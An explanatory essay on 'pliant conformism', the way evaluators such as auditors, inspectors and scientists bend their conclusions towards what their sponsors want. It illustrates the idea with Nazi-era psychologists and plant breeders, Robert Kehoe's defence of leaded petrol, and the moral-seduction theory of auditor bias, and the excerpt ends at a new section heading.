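# Pliant conformism among experts: how professional self-interest shapes what evaluators certify for their sponsors

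## What is pliant conformism, and how does it differ from coercion, fraud and honest error?

Pliant conformism occurs when experts bend their conclusions towards what a sponsor wants for professional reasons, without being threatened and often without wishing to deceive. The sponsor wants a favourable conclusion and controls something the expert needs. Sponsors may provide money, but they may also hold the only data, decide who gets access to a plant or product, award the next contract, or have enough influence in a field to make or ruin a reputation. The experts of most interest are evaluators, such as auditors, test engineers and safety inspectors, who certify for other people's use that something meets a standard or that a risk is acceptable.

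"Pliant conformism" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Auditing researchers study much of the same behaviour under the name "client pressure", and philosophers of science study it under the name "industry bias", but neither term covers all of it.

An evaluator is pliant if, given the same evidence and no threat, her conclusion would change with what the sponsor wanted. An evaluator who would write the same report for a sponsor with the opposite hopes is not pliant, however large the fee and however welcome the report. A pliant evaluator's conclusion can still be true, since the test is whether it depends on the sponsor's wishes. An engineer who passes every boiler for a paying manufacturer will pass plenty of safe ones, but a buyer can learn nothing from her certificates about whether a boiler is safe.

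The sponsor also doesn't have to ask experts to conform. According to *The Changing Temptations of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, competition for grants leaves scientists to do most of the work of matching their aims to the sponsor's, and findings that confirm what the sponsor hoped for bring in more money.

### Why anyone has to take an evaluator's word

A tenant cannot measure the carbon monoxide in a boiler's flue, and a saver cannot audit a bank. Both rely on someone who can.

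The ideal for such a person is disinterestedness, which the sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, named as one of four norms that scientists hold themselves to. He distinguished it from altruism. Scientists have all sorts of motives, and he saw no good evidence that they are more upright than other people. He argued that they stay honest because fellow experts can test their results and punish cheats, so honesty is mostly in their own interest. Merton wanted to explain a "virtual absence of fraud" in science, which few people would now assert so confidently, but the second half of his argument has lasted better. Physicians and lawyers serve clients who cannot judge the work. Merton expected experts to have incentives to evade the norms when their dealings with lay people come to matter more than their dealings with peers, because lay people often cannot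 tell a genuine claim to scientific authority from a spurious one.

Much of the time, the people who rely on evaluators' reports cannot check them, and the colleagues who could may never see the file.

That creates a conflict of interest, which is different from pliant conformism. Bero (2018), in *Influences on Evidence*, defines a conflict of interest as a circumstance that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as personal gain, will unduly influence professional judgement. The risk exists from the day the evaluator signs the contract, whether or not the secondary interest later influences their judgement.

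### Threats, lies, mistakes and convictions

Coercion works by force or threats. Galileo withdrew his claim that the Earth moves because the Inquisition left him no tolerable alternative, so his recantation is not evidence of his scientific judgement.

Most cases are less clear-cut. *Coercion*, Kiener's encyclopedia entry on the philosophy of the subject, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off for not complying, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off for complying. Both definitions need a baseline. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set the terms of the debate, distinguished two: the course of events one would normally expect, and the course of events that morality requires. These can differ for an evaluator. Suppose a manufacturer has renewed a laboratory's contract every year for ten years, and the laboratory fears that failing a boiler will end the renewals.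 Non-renewal would leave the laboratory worse off than it would normally expect to be, so by the first baseline the prospect works like a threat. But the manufacturer doesn't owe the laboratory a renewal, so by the second the laboratory would only be missing out on a favour.

If the manufacturer says outright that a fail means no renewal, some philosophers would still call that coercion because, like blackmail, it ties an act that is legitimate by itself to an improper demand. Others hold that even an offer can coerce when the party making it has closed off the alternatives, which might describe a sponsor that shuts critical evaluators out of a whole field. The boundary with coercion is therefore unclear, but a case is clearly pliant conformism when nobody states a condition and the evaluator could bear the consequences of refusing.

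A single sponsor can use force on some experts while others work with it willingly. In *The crisis in American science*, the historian Mark Walker dates the Nazi purge of Jewish and leftist scientists from April 1933, and adds that a significant number of competent German scientists were willing to take the empty posts and work with the regime. According to a New York Review of Books summary of two histories of their professions, psychologists and psychotherapists advanced in those years by "offering compromises of their own accord".

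Fraud requires a falsehood and a guilty state of mind. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research that the Public Health Service supports. Its rule requires an institution that recommends a finding of misconduct to say whether the researcher fabricated, falsified or plagiarised, and whether this was done intentionally, knowingly or recklessly (ORI, 2024). The rule does not cover "honest error or differences of opinion" (quoted in Report on Research Compliance, 2024). An engineer who writes down a reading of 97 without lighting the boiler commits fraud in the ordinary sense. An engineer who measures 97, knows that the instrument could be out by 5, and calls the result a pass against a limit of 100 holds an opinion that a stricter colleague would not share. A rule of this kind provides no grounds for action against her. *Debunking the Myth of Value-Neutral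 Virginity*, a paper on how scientists behave, uses jaywalking as a comparison for infractions that a professional community agrees to ignore. It predicts that such infractions will be frequent and barely concealed because they carry so little risk to reputation.

Good faith is an imperfect test for telling honest error from pliant conformism, because a pliant evaluator may also act in good faith if her judgement has drifted towards the client without her noticing, which is called moral seduction. ORI at first proposed to define honest error as "a mistake made in good faith" but dropped the definition after commenters suggested that it was unnecessary, the National Law Review reports. A better mark of an honest error is that it would stay the same if the sponsor wanted a different result. For example, physicists took four decades to work out why detectors caught fewer neutrinos from the Sun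 than theory predicted, and for most of that time reviewers and commentators largely shared the same mistaken assumptions. Those mistakes served no sponsor, since solar neutrinos, as Issues in Science and Technology points out, carried no political or economic stakes.

Shared conviction can look like pliancy. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto supporting their country's side in the war. Merton describes how German, French and English scientists then accused the enemy's researchers of bias, dishonesty and incompetence. Insofar as they meant it, the bad judgement was their own, and they would not have changed their minds, at least not quickly, if their governments had wanted something different.

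Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A common example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US Congress set up in 1887 to restrain the railways and which critics later accused of shielding them from competition by road hauliers. Capture affects a public body with power over the rules and can work by changing them, whereas pliant conformism affects an expert's judgement and can occur without any change to the rules.

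### Knowledge falsification

The existing concept closest to pliant conformism is knowledge falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for misstating what one knows under social pressure. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) illustrates it with Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that stood beside buried chemical waste. An official who endorses reports of a huge danger there, despite knowing of data that cast doubt on them, falsifies knowledge. If the same official pretends to support a plan to relocate the residents, that is preference falsification, because it misstates what the official wants.

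Saying the opposite of what one thinks is the extreme form, but Kuran and Sunstein also count weaker ones, such as suppressing doubt about a report's accuracy or presenting intense fear as mild concern. They treat social approval as a "subsidy" and disapproval as a "tax", and note that a rich person or a senior bureaucrat can hand out more of both than a poor person or a clerk. Sponsors generally have this greater power too.

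Some of Kuran and Sunstein's smaller observations also apply well to evaluators. People sometimes misrepresent their views just to avoid having to explain themselves, since the burden of proof falls on whoever departs from the accepted view. An inspector who fails a boiler will probably have to defend the decision at length, which she would not have to do if she passed it. People also seek what Kuran and Sunstein call reputational insurance. An official who thinks a waste spill is harmless may make it sound worse than she thinks it is before anyone pressures her, in case the public later decides it was serious.

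Kuran's concept is wider than pliant conformism because the pressure can be an outright threat. Governments can take a person's life or property, as The New Republic's review of Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, says. The concept is also narrower, because it requires a gap between private belief and public statement. An engineer who privately thinks a boiler is marginal but certifies it to keep the client is both falsifying knowledge and being pliant. If she has persuaded herself that safety margins are stricter than necessary, she is no longer falsifying anything, but her conclusion still depends on what the client wants. Kuran and Sunstein do describe one way in which falsified statements change sincere beliefs. Listeners who know that public talk is partly feigned still don't discount it enough.

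In their account, the pressure comes largely from a crowd, as the word "conformism" suggests. When an auditor decides whether to sign off, the crowd may matter less than whoever controls the auditor's prospects. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a paper on AI auditors that first reviews research on human ones, cites a study in which pressure from a superior made auditors more willing to sign off on a materially misstated balance, while pressure from peers had no significant effect. A single study is limited evidence for this contrast. According to the same review, client pressure moves human auditors towards the client's position, up to a limit.

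### A boiler that reads 97

In an invented example, a standard allows a boiler to emit at most 100 units of carbon monoxide, and an engineer working for the manufacturer measures 97. Her instrument is accurate to plus or minus 5, so the true figure probably lies between 92 and 102. If that is a 95 per cent range and the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a 12 per cent chance that the boiler exceeds the limit. She can easily pass it without lying.

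She can start with how she treats the margin of uncertainty. If she compares the reading alone with the limit, the boiler passes, since 97 is under 100. Under a stricter rule, she adds the uncertainty to the reading, gets 102, and withholds the pass; no reading above 95 would pass. Under a more lenient rule, she fails a boiler only when the reading minus the uncertainty is over the limit, so even a reading of 104 would pass. Competent engineers could defend any of these rules, depending on whether they think it worse to sell a bad boiler or to scrap a good one.

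Repeat tests are good practice, but they give the engineer discretion because she decides when to stop. Averaging four independent readings would halve the random error to 2.5, so if they averaged 97 the boiler would pass even the strict rule, at 99.5. Suppose instead that the true figure is 102. A single reading then has about a 22 per cent chance of falling below 100. If she runs up to three tests and stops at the first reading below 100, her chance of getting one rises to about 52 per cent. She may have a decent reason for every repeat (the sensor was cold, the burner had not settled). She is close to falsification if she hides the earlier readings, but it is harder to say whether she is if she lists them in an appendix as warm-up runs. The sponsor's wish has affected which readings exist, so the counterfactual test has to hold fixed the boiler and everything the engineer could have measured.

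The evaluator also chooses how to word the result. "The measured value was below the limit", "the test found no exceedance" and "the test could not rule out an exceedance" are all true descriptions of the same measurement of 97, but a buyer will take the first two as a pass and the third as a warning.

She can also choose the scope. A test at steady full load, with clean fuel and a new burner, leaves out the minutes after start-up, when this boiler burns dirtier. The certificate's wording, "at rated load", is accurate.

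Real disputes have followed the same pattern. *The Limits of Conventional Justification* (Ohnesorge, 2020) discusses bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient that is toxic because it resembles human oestrogen. Many government-funded studies found it carcinogenic, while industry-funded experiments kept using a strain of rat that is insensitive to oestrogen, which is a choice of scope. In a study funded by the Chemical Manufacturers' Association, the epidemiologist Richard Doll left brain cancers out of his calculation of the death risk from vinyl chloride, another chemical used in plastics. He gave a reason that, taken alone, sounds like ordinary scientific caution. He argued that the link to brain cancer had been proposed only in the study under review and that nobody had tested it independently.

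Perhaps some of it was. Evidence alone does not settle how much evidence is enough, and whoever sets the threshold has to weigh false alarms against missed dangers. An industry scientist could reply that these plastics are useful and that the critics accept too many false alarms. Torsten Wilholt's *Bias and values in scientific research* (2009) answers that researchers need shared conventions to trust one another's results, and that bias means breaking a convention to make a preferred result more likely. Ohnesorge objects that the convention itself may work badly and happen to suit industry, in which case following it faithfully is part of the problem.

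The counterfactual test answers the industry scientist's reply fairly well. An engineer who sincerely thinks false alarms are costly will use the lenient margin for a tenants' association that wants the boiler condemned, just as she does for the manufacturer. If she is stricter for the tenants, her leniency did not come from her own values. Ohnesorge's objection is harder to meet. Where a whole trade has settled on the lenient rule because manufacturers like it, an engineer who applies it to every client passes the test, and boilers still go out at 104. An engineer who was always lenient, and whom the manufacturer picked for that reason, also passes, but that is a selection effect and doesn't distort anyone's judgement. To tell these engineers apart, someone would have to compare what each writes for the manufacturer with what she writes for the tenants, and the buyer has only one certificate.

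## What have experts done when they were rewarded and not forced?

Historians can look at what experts offered before anyone demanded it and at what they did once the sponsor lost interest, though they can't test what the same experts would have written for a sponsor with the opposite hopes. German psychology between 1933 and 1945 is one of the better documented cases, largely thanks to Ulfried Geuter's *The Professionalisation of Psychology in Nazi Germany*, which draws on archives and interviews with psychologists of the period.

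### Psychologists and the German officer corps

In 1933 psychology in Germany was a well-known science but hardly a profession. Only about half of the universities had a chair in it. In 1930 just thirty professional psychologists worked in public bodies, according to the catalogue entry for Geuter's book at Oorlogsbronnen, a Dutch portal for Second World War sources. Psychologists wanted to change this well before Hitler came to power. In 1929 the officers of their national society signed a manifesto demanding more recognition for psychology because it was useful in schools, courts, industry and medicine. Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, called the manifesto a "revolution of the rabble" and suggested to his colleague Max Wertheimer that they resign.

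The army took on civilian psychologists to help choose officers because the Treaty of Versailles limited it to 100,000 men, who enlisted for twelve years, so a badly chosen officer could stay for years. After Hitler brought back conscription in 1935, the officer corps grew from 3,858 to more than 20,000 by the autumn of 1938, and the number of military psychologists rose tenfold. According to the 1985 review of Geuter in The New York Review of Books, they had a monopoly on the selection of officers. By about 1940 the Wehrmacht, the German armed forces, had around 250 posts for psychologists and employed 450 of them.

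Some of this growth came from good salesmanship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Officer Personnel Selection German Navy 1925 1945* (1947) describes a Dr Mierke, well liked in high naval circles, who convinced the navy to select its trainees with his tests. The navy let him work as he saw fit, and his psychologists selected nearly every officer in the pre-war fleet.

The tests took three days at first and later one. Examiners inferred a candidate's character from how he spoke, held himself and behaved. Psychologists already practised this kind of diagnosis, which they called characterology, but Geuter finds that their language became more like the army's. They came to define a healthy man by his will, initiative, courage and ability to lead, qualities the Prussian military code had long prized.

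The psychologists accommodated the army in their standard, and probably not in their individual verdicts. The army was the sponsor and also relied on the results, so it had no use for an examiner who passed weak candidates to be agreeable. But it could use a science of character whose ideal person resembled a Prussian lieutenant. An examiner could apply that standard honestly to every boy. Geuter thinks it is hard to say whether selection by psychologists improved the army at all. His reviewer gives the psychologists more credit, citing a military historian's high opinion of the German army's cohesion and morale. That is weak evidence for the tests, since the army fought on for almost three years after it stopped using them.

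Psychologists were open about what they hoped to gain. In 1938 Max Simoneit, the scientific director of Wehrmacht psychology, wrote that psychology becomes really important only when it provides diagnoses "for state purposes", a remark with which Geuter opens his *Introduction* (1992). The regime rewarded psychologists with new university posts and, in 1941, with a state diploma in psychology. The diploma prescribed a course of training, gave its holders access to certain jobs and kept unqualified competitors out. Doctors, who regarded the sick as their own territory, opposed the diploma without success.

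### What usefulness bought

About nine months after the diploma was introduced, the military, the largest employer of psychologists, began closing its psychological services. On 15 April 1942 the air force's head of training ordered an end to aptitude tests for flying personnel. On 22 May the army's high command ordered its testing inspectorate and test stations to close from 1 July. *The disbanding of psychological services in the Luftwaffe and the army* (1992), Geuter's chapter, attributes the closures mainly to heavy losses and a new policy on recruiting officers. The army was short of officers, so it had fewer candidates to choose between, and by then it had seen most of them in combat. The navy kept its psychologists until the end of the war, but from July 1942 it no longer required officer applicants to take the tests.

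The military psychology service was safe only while its usefulness helped the sponsor with a selection problem, and seven years of willing work did not protect it after that. The civilian gains lasted much longer. *Die Entwicklung des Psychologiestudiums in Deutschland* (Weber et al., 2024) describes how universities were still setting up chairs to teach for the diploma when the test stations closed, and how the degree became the leading one in German psychology in the twentieth century. After the war, German psychologists cited their earlier success when they recommended military psychology to the new West German army. Many of them remembered the Wehrmacht as an "oasis" from ideology.

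In *Science, profession, and power* (1992), a later chapter, Geuter rejects the claim that psychology as a whole "prostituted itself" to the Nazi regime, along with the opposite and more comfortable claim that the regime oppressed it. Psychologists did try to place their discipline at the service of the organs of Nazi rule, but they had little to offer because they knew no methods of propaganda and had done no research on its influence. As far as Geuter knows, the regime did not use them in persecution, torture or murder. The Wehrmacht may have benefited from their work, but it hardly depended on it. The records document psychologists' eagerness to serve much better than the service they actually provided.

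Psychotherapists made a similar bargain from a weaker position, since the Nazis despised psychoanalysis as a "Jewish science". The historian Geoffrey Cocks found that psychotherapy became far more important under Hitler than before. Its practitioners were lucky that their leader, Matthias Göring, was a cousin of Hermann Göring, the head of the air force. They also gave their field an old-fashioned Germanic name, *Seelenheilkunde* (the healing of souls), dropped conspicuous Freudian terms such as the Oedipus complex, and denounced Freud in public while often still using his ideas. In Kuran's terms, much of this was knowledge falsification.

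In 1936 they founded what became known as the Göring Institute. It raised its own funds for three years. From 1939 it received money from the German Labour Front and the air force, and later from Hermann Göring's Reich Research Council. The institute also judged its own results, and counted 446 of the 641 outpatients from its first five years (70 per cent) as at least somewhat improved, including 33 as "cured". The reviewer wonders what the criteria were. He presumes that therapists aimed to turn the sick into healthy members of the national community. A therapist with that aim might record a recovery where an analyst interested in the patient's independence would not.

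### Plant breeders who needed no orders

In *Research for Autarky*, Heim (2001) studied several institutes of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Germany's most prestigious research organisation, that worked on sources of food, including crops such as beans and barley. The Nazi regime wanted Germany to do without imported food and raw materials, and later to exploit conquered land in the east. Heim found that political control of research was unnecessary, and would even have been counterproductive, "as long as scientists were offered good research and career opportunities".

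Officials gave better access to funds to work they classified as important for warfare, and scientists adjusted their projects to qualify. During the war, scientists also gained confiscated buildings, new posts in occupied countries and the seed collections of Soviet colleagues, which were among the best in the world. Some scientists did more than anyone had asked. In 1937 the director of the institute for freshwater research drew up detailed plans to reorganise the whole freshwater fishing sector for the regime's Four Year Plan, including compulsory fish days in public canteens.

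In *Autarky and Lebensraum*, Wieland offers a rival explanation for this enthusiasm. Plant breeders had argued for agricultural self-sufficiency since before the First World War, when the argument helped raise the standing of their young, low-status discipline. In 1917 Erwin Baur, the geneticist who later founded the society's breeding institute, co-wrote a proposal for the institute that already named self-sufficiency as its goal. By 1930 he could announce the sweet lupin, a protein-rich fodder plant that grew on poor soil. On this account, the breeders were not pliant, because the Nazis paid them to do what they already wanted to do and they would have reached the same conclusions under another sponsor.

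That is probably right about self-sufficiency as a goal, but it fits some of the details less well. Max Koernicke of Bonn won a grant to breed olive trees for the German climate by arguing that the country had to take every chance to overcome its shortage of oils and fats. The trees failed. In 1936 the regime forced the society to appoint Wilhelm Rudorf as Baur's successor, although an expert committee doubted his qualifications. His institute's budget passed one million Reichsmarks in 1937–38 and had doubled by 1942–43. Rudorf's case also qualifies Heim's finding a little, because the regime took care over who directed the research even though nobody had to control it.

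The same incentives led a few breeders to work with the SS at Auschwitz. Rudorf's institute worked on kok-saghyz, a relative of the dandelion with rubber in its roots, and cooperated with an SS research station there that used women prisoners for breeding and laboratory work. In 1944 the institute moved its rubber research to Auschwitz. One of its scientists, Richard Böhme, took charge there and threatened to send the prisoner who headed the laboratory back to the main camp. Wieland notes that when American officials asked another breeder, Theodor Roemer, to continue the rubber project after the war, he refused because the region now needed potatoes, bread, sugar and butter. The food shortage was real, but Roemer and his colleagues had adapted to the new priorities as quickly as they had to the old ones.

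### "Apolitical" experts

Most of these people said, and many presumably believed, that they had kept out of politics. *Collaborative relations and irresponsible purity* (Walker, 2024) sets out the historian Herbert Mehrtens's attempt to explain how they could believe this. Mathematicians define their discipline as solving mathematical problems and nothing else. But they still need posts, money and students, so somebody has to bargain with whoever holds power, offering knowledge and political loyalty in return for resources and legitimacy. Because the definition of mathematics leaves out this bargaining, mathematicians can take part in it and sincerely feel that they have done only mathematics, which Mehrtens called "irresponsible purity".

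Mehrtens illustrated this with two mathematicians. Ludwig Bieberbach embraced Nazism and promoted an "Aryan mathematics". Emil Gumbel, a pacifist, published statistics on right-wing political violence in the 1920s and went into exile. Mathematicians remember Bieberbach for his theorems, treat his politics as regrettable but incidental, and have largely forgotten Gumbel. Mehrtens thought this choice revealing, because a profession that wanted to combine good mathematics with responsible politics would have valued Gumbel more.

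Mark Walker uses the term "apolitical ideology of science" to mean that scientists engage in politics, inside and outside their disciplines, while describing their work as a pure search for truth. Mehrtens spoke of "collaboration", but Heim, Sachse and Walker prefer "cooperation" in *The Kaiser Wilhelm Society under National Socialism*, because "collaboration" could suggest that science and politics were on opposite sides and that the scientist had betrayed his own side. They also reject the earlier, kinder verdict of the historian Kristie Macrakis, who described the society's conduct as accommodation and "passive opposition". In their view, the society defended its independence as any institution would, and otherwise prospered.

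Mehrtens's account explains a lot, but it may be too broad. Every discipline takes money from someone and most describe themselves as pure, so the account cannot identify the ones that bent their conclusions to suit a sponsor. It does explain why an expert's clear conscience is such poor evidence that she behaved well. If being a good scientist means only using correct methods, then when she examines her own conduct she will not ask who chose the question or what the answer is for.

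Lawyers, teachers and engineers behaved in much the same way, though they did not claim to be pure scientists. *The Perils of Professionalism* (Jarausch, 2012, reprinted from a 1986 article) traces their accommodation of the Nazis to the Depression, when unemployment and pay cuts led many of them to call for barriers against newcomers, women and Jewish competitors, which the Nazis then introduced. By 1937 a careers office for lawyers reported improving prospects, and engineers were in demand everywhere.

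Lawyers later lost independence and business. Officials told them to regard themselves as servants of the administration of justice first and as their clients' representatives second. In 1938 a party advice service, staffed by lawyers, talked people out of going to court in 258,603 cases and referred only 39,872 to a lawyer for further action. The number of lawyers had meanwhile fallen from about 19,200 to about 15,000, mostly through the expulsion of Jewish colleagues, and so few students were entering the professions that officials began to worry about shortages. Jarausch calls this deprofessionalisation. It sounds like the reverse of what Geuter describes among psychologists, probably because lawyers had independence and a large market to lose, while psychologists began with thirty public posts.

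Jarausch draws three warnings from the episode, about greed, about obeying the letter of an ethics code while violating its purpose, and about putting the profession's interests above everyone else's. The second warning matters most for evaluators. Under the Nazis, the lawyers' ethics code kept its old rules against incompetence and added new offences, such as associating with Jews.

### Who was left to reward

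These experts did not work in a free country, so the claim that they acted without coercion needs testing. Geuter estimates that about a third of German academic psychologists lost their posts, Wertheimer among them. Many of the rewards came directly from this coercion, since a dismissed professor left a vacant chair. The experts who stayed and were rewarded were a selected group, so their behavior may be weak evidence of how psychologists in general would respond to offers of posts and money.

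The selection was less simple than it looks, however, because most of those dismissed lost their posts because of their ancestry, which does not show how readily someone will please a sponsor. Political dismissals and resignations did remove likely opponents. In April 1933 Köhler wrote a newspaper article praising James Franck, a Jewish physicist who had just resigned his chair in protest. Köhler expected to be arrested, fought for two years to protect his institute, and left for the United States in 1935.

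The removal of colleagues can't account for most of the experts' accommodation of the regime. By Jarausch's figures, the purge of Jewish professionals affected about 16 per cent of lawyers but under 1 per cent of engineers and teachers, yet engineers accommodated the regime at least as comfortably as lawyers did. Heim found that the breeding institute had no Jewish or left-wing scientists for the 1933 law to remove, and only one Jewish gardener, but it cooperated anyway.

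Fear is harder to rule out, because everyone who stayed had watched colleagues disappear. John Rittmeister, who headed the Göring Institute's outpatient department, belonged to a resistance group. The regime executed him in 1943, and the institute continued to operate. Less severe risks were more common, and they were hard to separate from rewards. The geneticist Hans Stubbe had to leave the breeding institute in 1936 after a partly political quarrel, and the secret police distrusted him. He still led two plant-collecting expeditions for the military high command and became director of a new institute in 1943.

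There is still good evidence that experts could often refuse. Heim and her co-authors conclude that the regime did not force scientists to carry out criminal research, but lifted the ethical rules, and some scientists took advantage. The authorities took no action against Köhler after his article, and he wrote the next year that the universities' fate would have been different if only twenty professors had fought the same battle. Carl Gustav Jung was in even less danger because he worked in Zurich. He headed the international society of psychotherapists and wrote in its journal about the differences between "Germanic and Jewish psychology" in terms that must have pleased the Nazi government. He also made room in the society for German Jewish therapists whom its German branch had shut out. He argued that medicine had to adapt because one can't protest against an avalanche.

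Many of the individual decisions can thus fairly be described as rewarded and not forced, but experts made them in a setting where secret police operated. Seeing what rewards do by themselves requires a case without secret police.

### Robert Kehoe and "normal" lead

In December 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive. That October the additive fatally poisoned five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. General Motors asked Robert Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati, to investigate the danger to workers. He became Ethyl's medical director and kept the job until 1958.

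Newspapers covered the deaths widely, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would spread lead among the public. Kehoe replied that such a useful product should be judged on facts, not opinions. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of independent experts examined 252 drivers, garage workers and others. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol. But it had worked for only a few months, and it warned that harm might take longer to appear and urged the government to continue the research.

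The industry, rather than the government, funded the research. Around 1930 Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont, which manufactured the additive, paid for a new laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, named after Charles Kettering, General Motors' head of research. Kehoe directed it until 1965. For most of that time it produced the bulk of the data on how people absorb and excrete lead, so public health officials had almost no other data to check his conclusions against.

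Jerome Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data" on Environmental Lead Poisoning*, reduces Kehoe's position to four claims: people absorb lead naturally, their bodies can cope with it, it does no harm below some threshold, and the public's exposure is far below that threshold. Kehoe put the threshold for poisoning at about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood and required anyone who disagreed to show him the data.

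Kehoe based the first claim on finding lead even in people who did not work with it. But his early controls worked in the same plant as the exposed men. In the 1930s he went to a farming village in Mexico, far from traffic and industry, and found lead there as well. He took this to confirm that lead was a normal part of human life, although the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery.

For the second claim he ran experiments that lasted years. Healthy volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead while his staff analysed everything they took in and excreted. When intake rose, excretion slowly rose too, until the two roughly balanced. The work was careful and much of it was sound, but a balance does not mean that the lead has left the body. Suppose, as a simplification, that the body excretes a fixed fraction *k* of the lead it holds each day. The amount it holds then settles at the daily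 intake divided by *k*. If *k* is one thousandth and a person absorbs 30 micrograms a day, the body ends up holding 30 milligrams. At 60 micrograms a day it ends up holding 60 milligrams, even though excretion still balances intake.

The threshold had a similar weakness. It was the level at which adult male workers became visibly ill, so it was poor evidence about whether lower levels caused subtle damage in small children.

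Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology with no particular interest in petrol, discredited the idea of "normal" lead. Kehoe had measured how much lead people typically carried and called that amount natural. Patterson had used lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, and had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory because lead from the air, the glassware and the chemicals kept contaminating his samples. He then found far more lead in the surface water of the oceans than in the depths, which suggested that most of it had arrived recently. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he estimated from the natural abundance of lead how much people would carry in an unpolluted world, and concluded that Americans had about a hundred times as much in their blood.

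Kehoe refereed that paper. He thought it was naive about biology but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. At a Senate hearing in 1966, he told Senator Edmund Muskie that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive. This was probably true, but having so much of the field's experience in one person was part of the problem. Patterson said he lost oil industry research money and a Public Health Service contract after he began publishing on lead pollution. He kept his university post and found other funds. In 1969, he and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's snow had risen more than two-hundredfold since 800 BC, most sharply after 1940.

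Other researchers challenged the threshold. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the milk teeth of Massachusetts schoolchildren who had no symptoms of poisoning, and found that those with more lead scored lower on intelligence tests and behaved worse in class. National surveys then linked blood lead to petrol. Average levels in Americans fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre between 1976 and 1980, as the use of leaded petrol declined. Since 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has used 3.5 micrograms to flag children with unusually high exposure. This isn't a threshold for illness, so it can't fairly be compared with Kehoe's 80, but the agency knows of no level that is safe for children.

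Commercial interests, as well as evidence, helped end the use of leaded petrol. General Motors, one of the laboratory's original sponsors, had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. By 1970 it wanted unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that it planned to fit to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. It no longer needed the finding it had helped to fund, that leaded petrol was safe. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

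Some of Kehoe's mistakes were honest by any definition. Laboratories everywhere had trouble with contaminated samples, and many scientists with no tie to Ethyl accepted his figures. He also helped make the additive's manufacture much safer, which benefited both the workers and the company. The pottery is harder to excuse, and so is his rule of proof, under which ignorance always counted in favour of continued sales. We cannot tell from the record whether he would have applied that rule to a product his sponsors wanted off the market.

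Yet Kehoe's case removes the main doubt about the German cases. He had not been selected by a purge, and he had no police to fear. He could publish, his critics could speak at the same conferences, and a Senate committee could question him in public. Industry money, his own laboratory and a near-monopoly on the data were enough to keep his view dominant for about forty years.

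## How can an honest evaluator's judgement shift without the evaluator noticing?

Robert Kehoe may well have believed everything he told the Senate about lead. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) offer a theory of how a professional in his position could come to such a belief honestly. They argue that most professionals don't notice the pressures that gradually build up on them to slant their conclusions, a process they call moral seduction. Their main example is auditors. They wrote after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. A company's managers choose its auditor and can replace it. They may also buy consulting from the same firm and offer jobs to its staff.

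### One concession at a time

An honest evaluator's judgement can shift when the evidence supports more than one reading. An auditor may have to judge whether a customer will ever pay a doubtful debt, or how much a brand name is worth. People with a stake in the answer look for evidence that favours the one they want, and they examine contrary evidence more harshly when they can't ignore it. This probably feels like ordinary care to them.

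An auditor's attachment to the client determines which answer she wants. She knows the client's staff personally, while the investors who rely on her report are strangers. She also approves or rejects accounts that the client has prepared, and people are more willing to endorse someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

In the first year, the auditor accepts a practice that the accounting rules barely permit. The next year, the client slightly breaks the rules, but she ignores it because objecting would cast doubt on her earlier decision. In the third year, she endorses accounts that plainly break the rules because she would otherwise have to admit two years of mistakes, and she hopes the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year, she and the client are hiding what they did. At each stage, she would lose income and goodwill immediately if she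 refused, while going along brings only some chance of disgrace later, and people facing such a choice tend to take the risk.

The theory describes a four-year sequence that starts with an honest auditor and ends with fraud. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues present this sequence as a hypothesis, and it is the part of the theory with the least direct evidence.

### Calculation or sincere belief?

Economic models of auditing have usually assumed that an auditor chooses between doing an honest audit and colluding with the managers. If so, a pliant evaluator knows the true answer and withholds it. She should reveal it when someone pays her for it in private. Her slant should grow with what she stands to gain and shrink as penalties get heavier.

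If the moral seduction account is right, the evaluator's private estimate has shifted as well. Paying her to be accurate will not correct it, because she already thinks she is accurate. She will favour a client even when little money is at stake, and will sincerely deny doing so. Bazerman and Loewenstein, two of the researchers behind this work, applied this reasoning to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees company accounts. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, they advised the SEC to remove conflicts of interest instead of improving training or strengthening sanctions.

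The opening example that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues use fits their theory of unconscious bias badly. Partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers had been holding investments in companies that the firm audited. The rules against this were unambiguous, so the partners had no evidence to interpret, and they had advance warning that regulators would check, yet few of them complied. US regulators also found that Arthur Andersen had conspired to hide accurate figures about a client, Waste Management. Some auditors clearly do knowingly do wrong. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think that these auditors are the exception, but nobody has counted them. Court records can't supply a count, because an auditor who left no incriminating memo may have been either sincere or careful to leave no trace.

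Unlike an investigator, an experimenter can pay an evaluator for an honest answer in private and compare it with the public one.

### Learning the facts before learning the side

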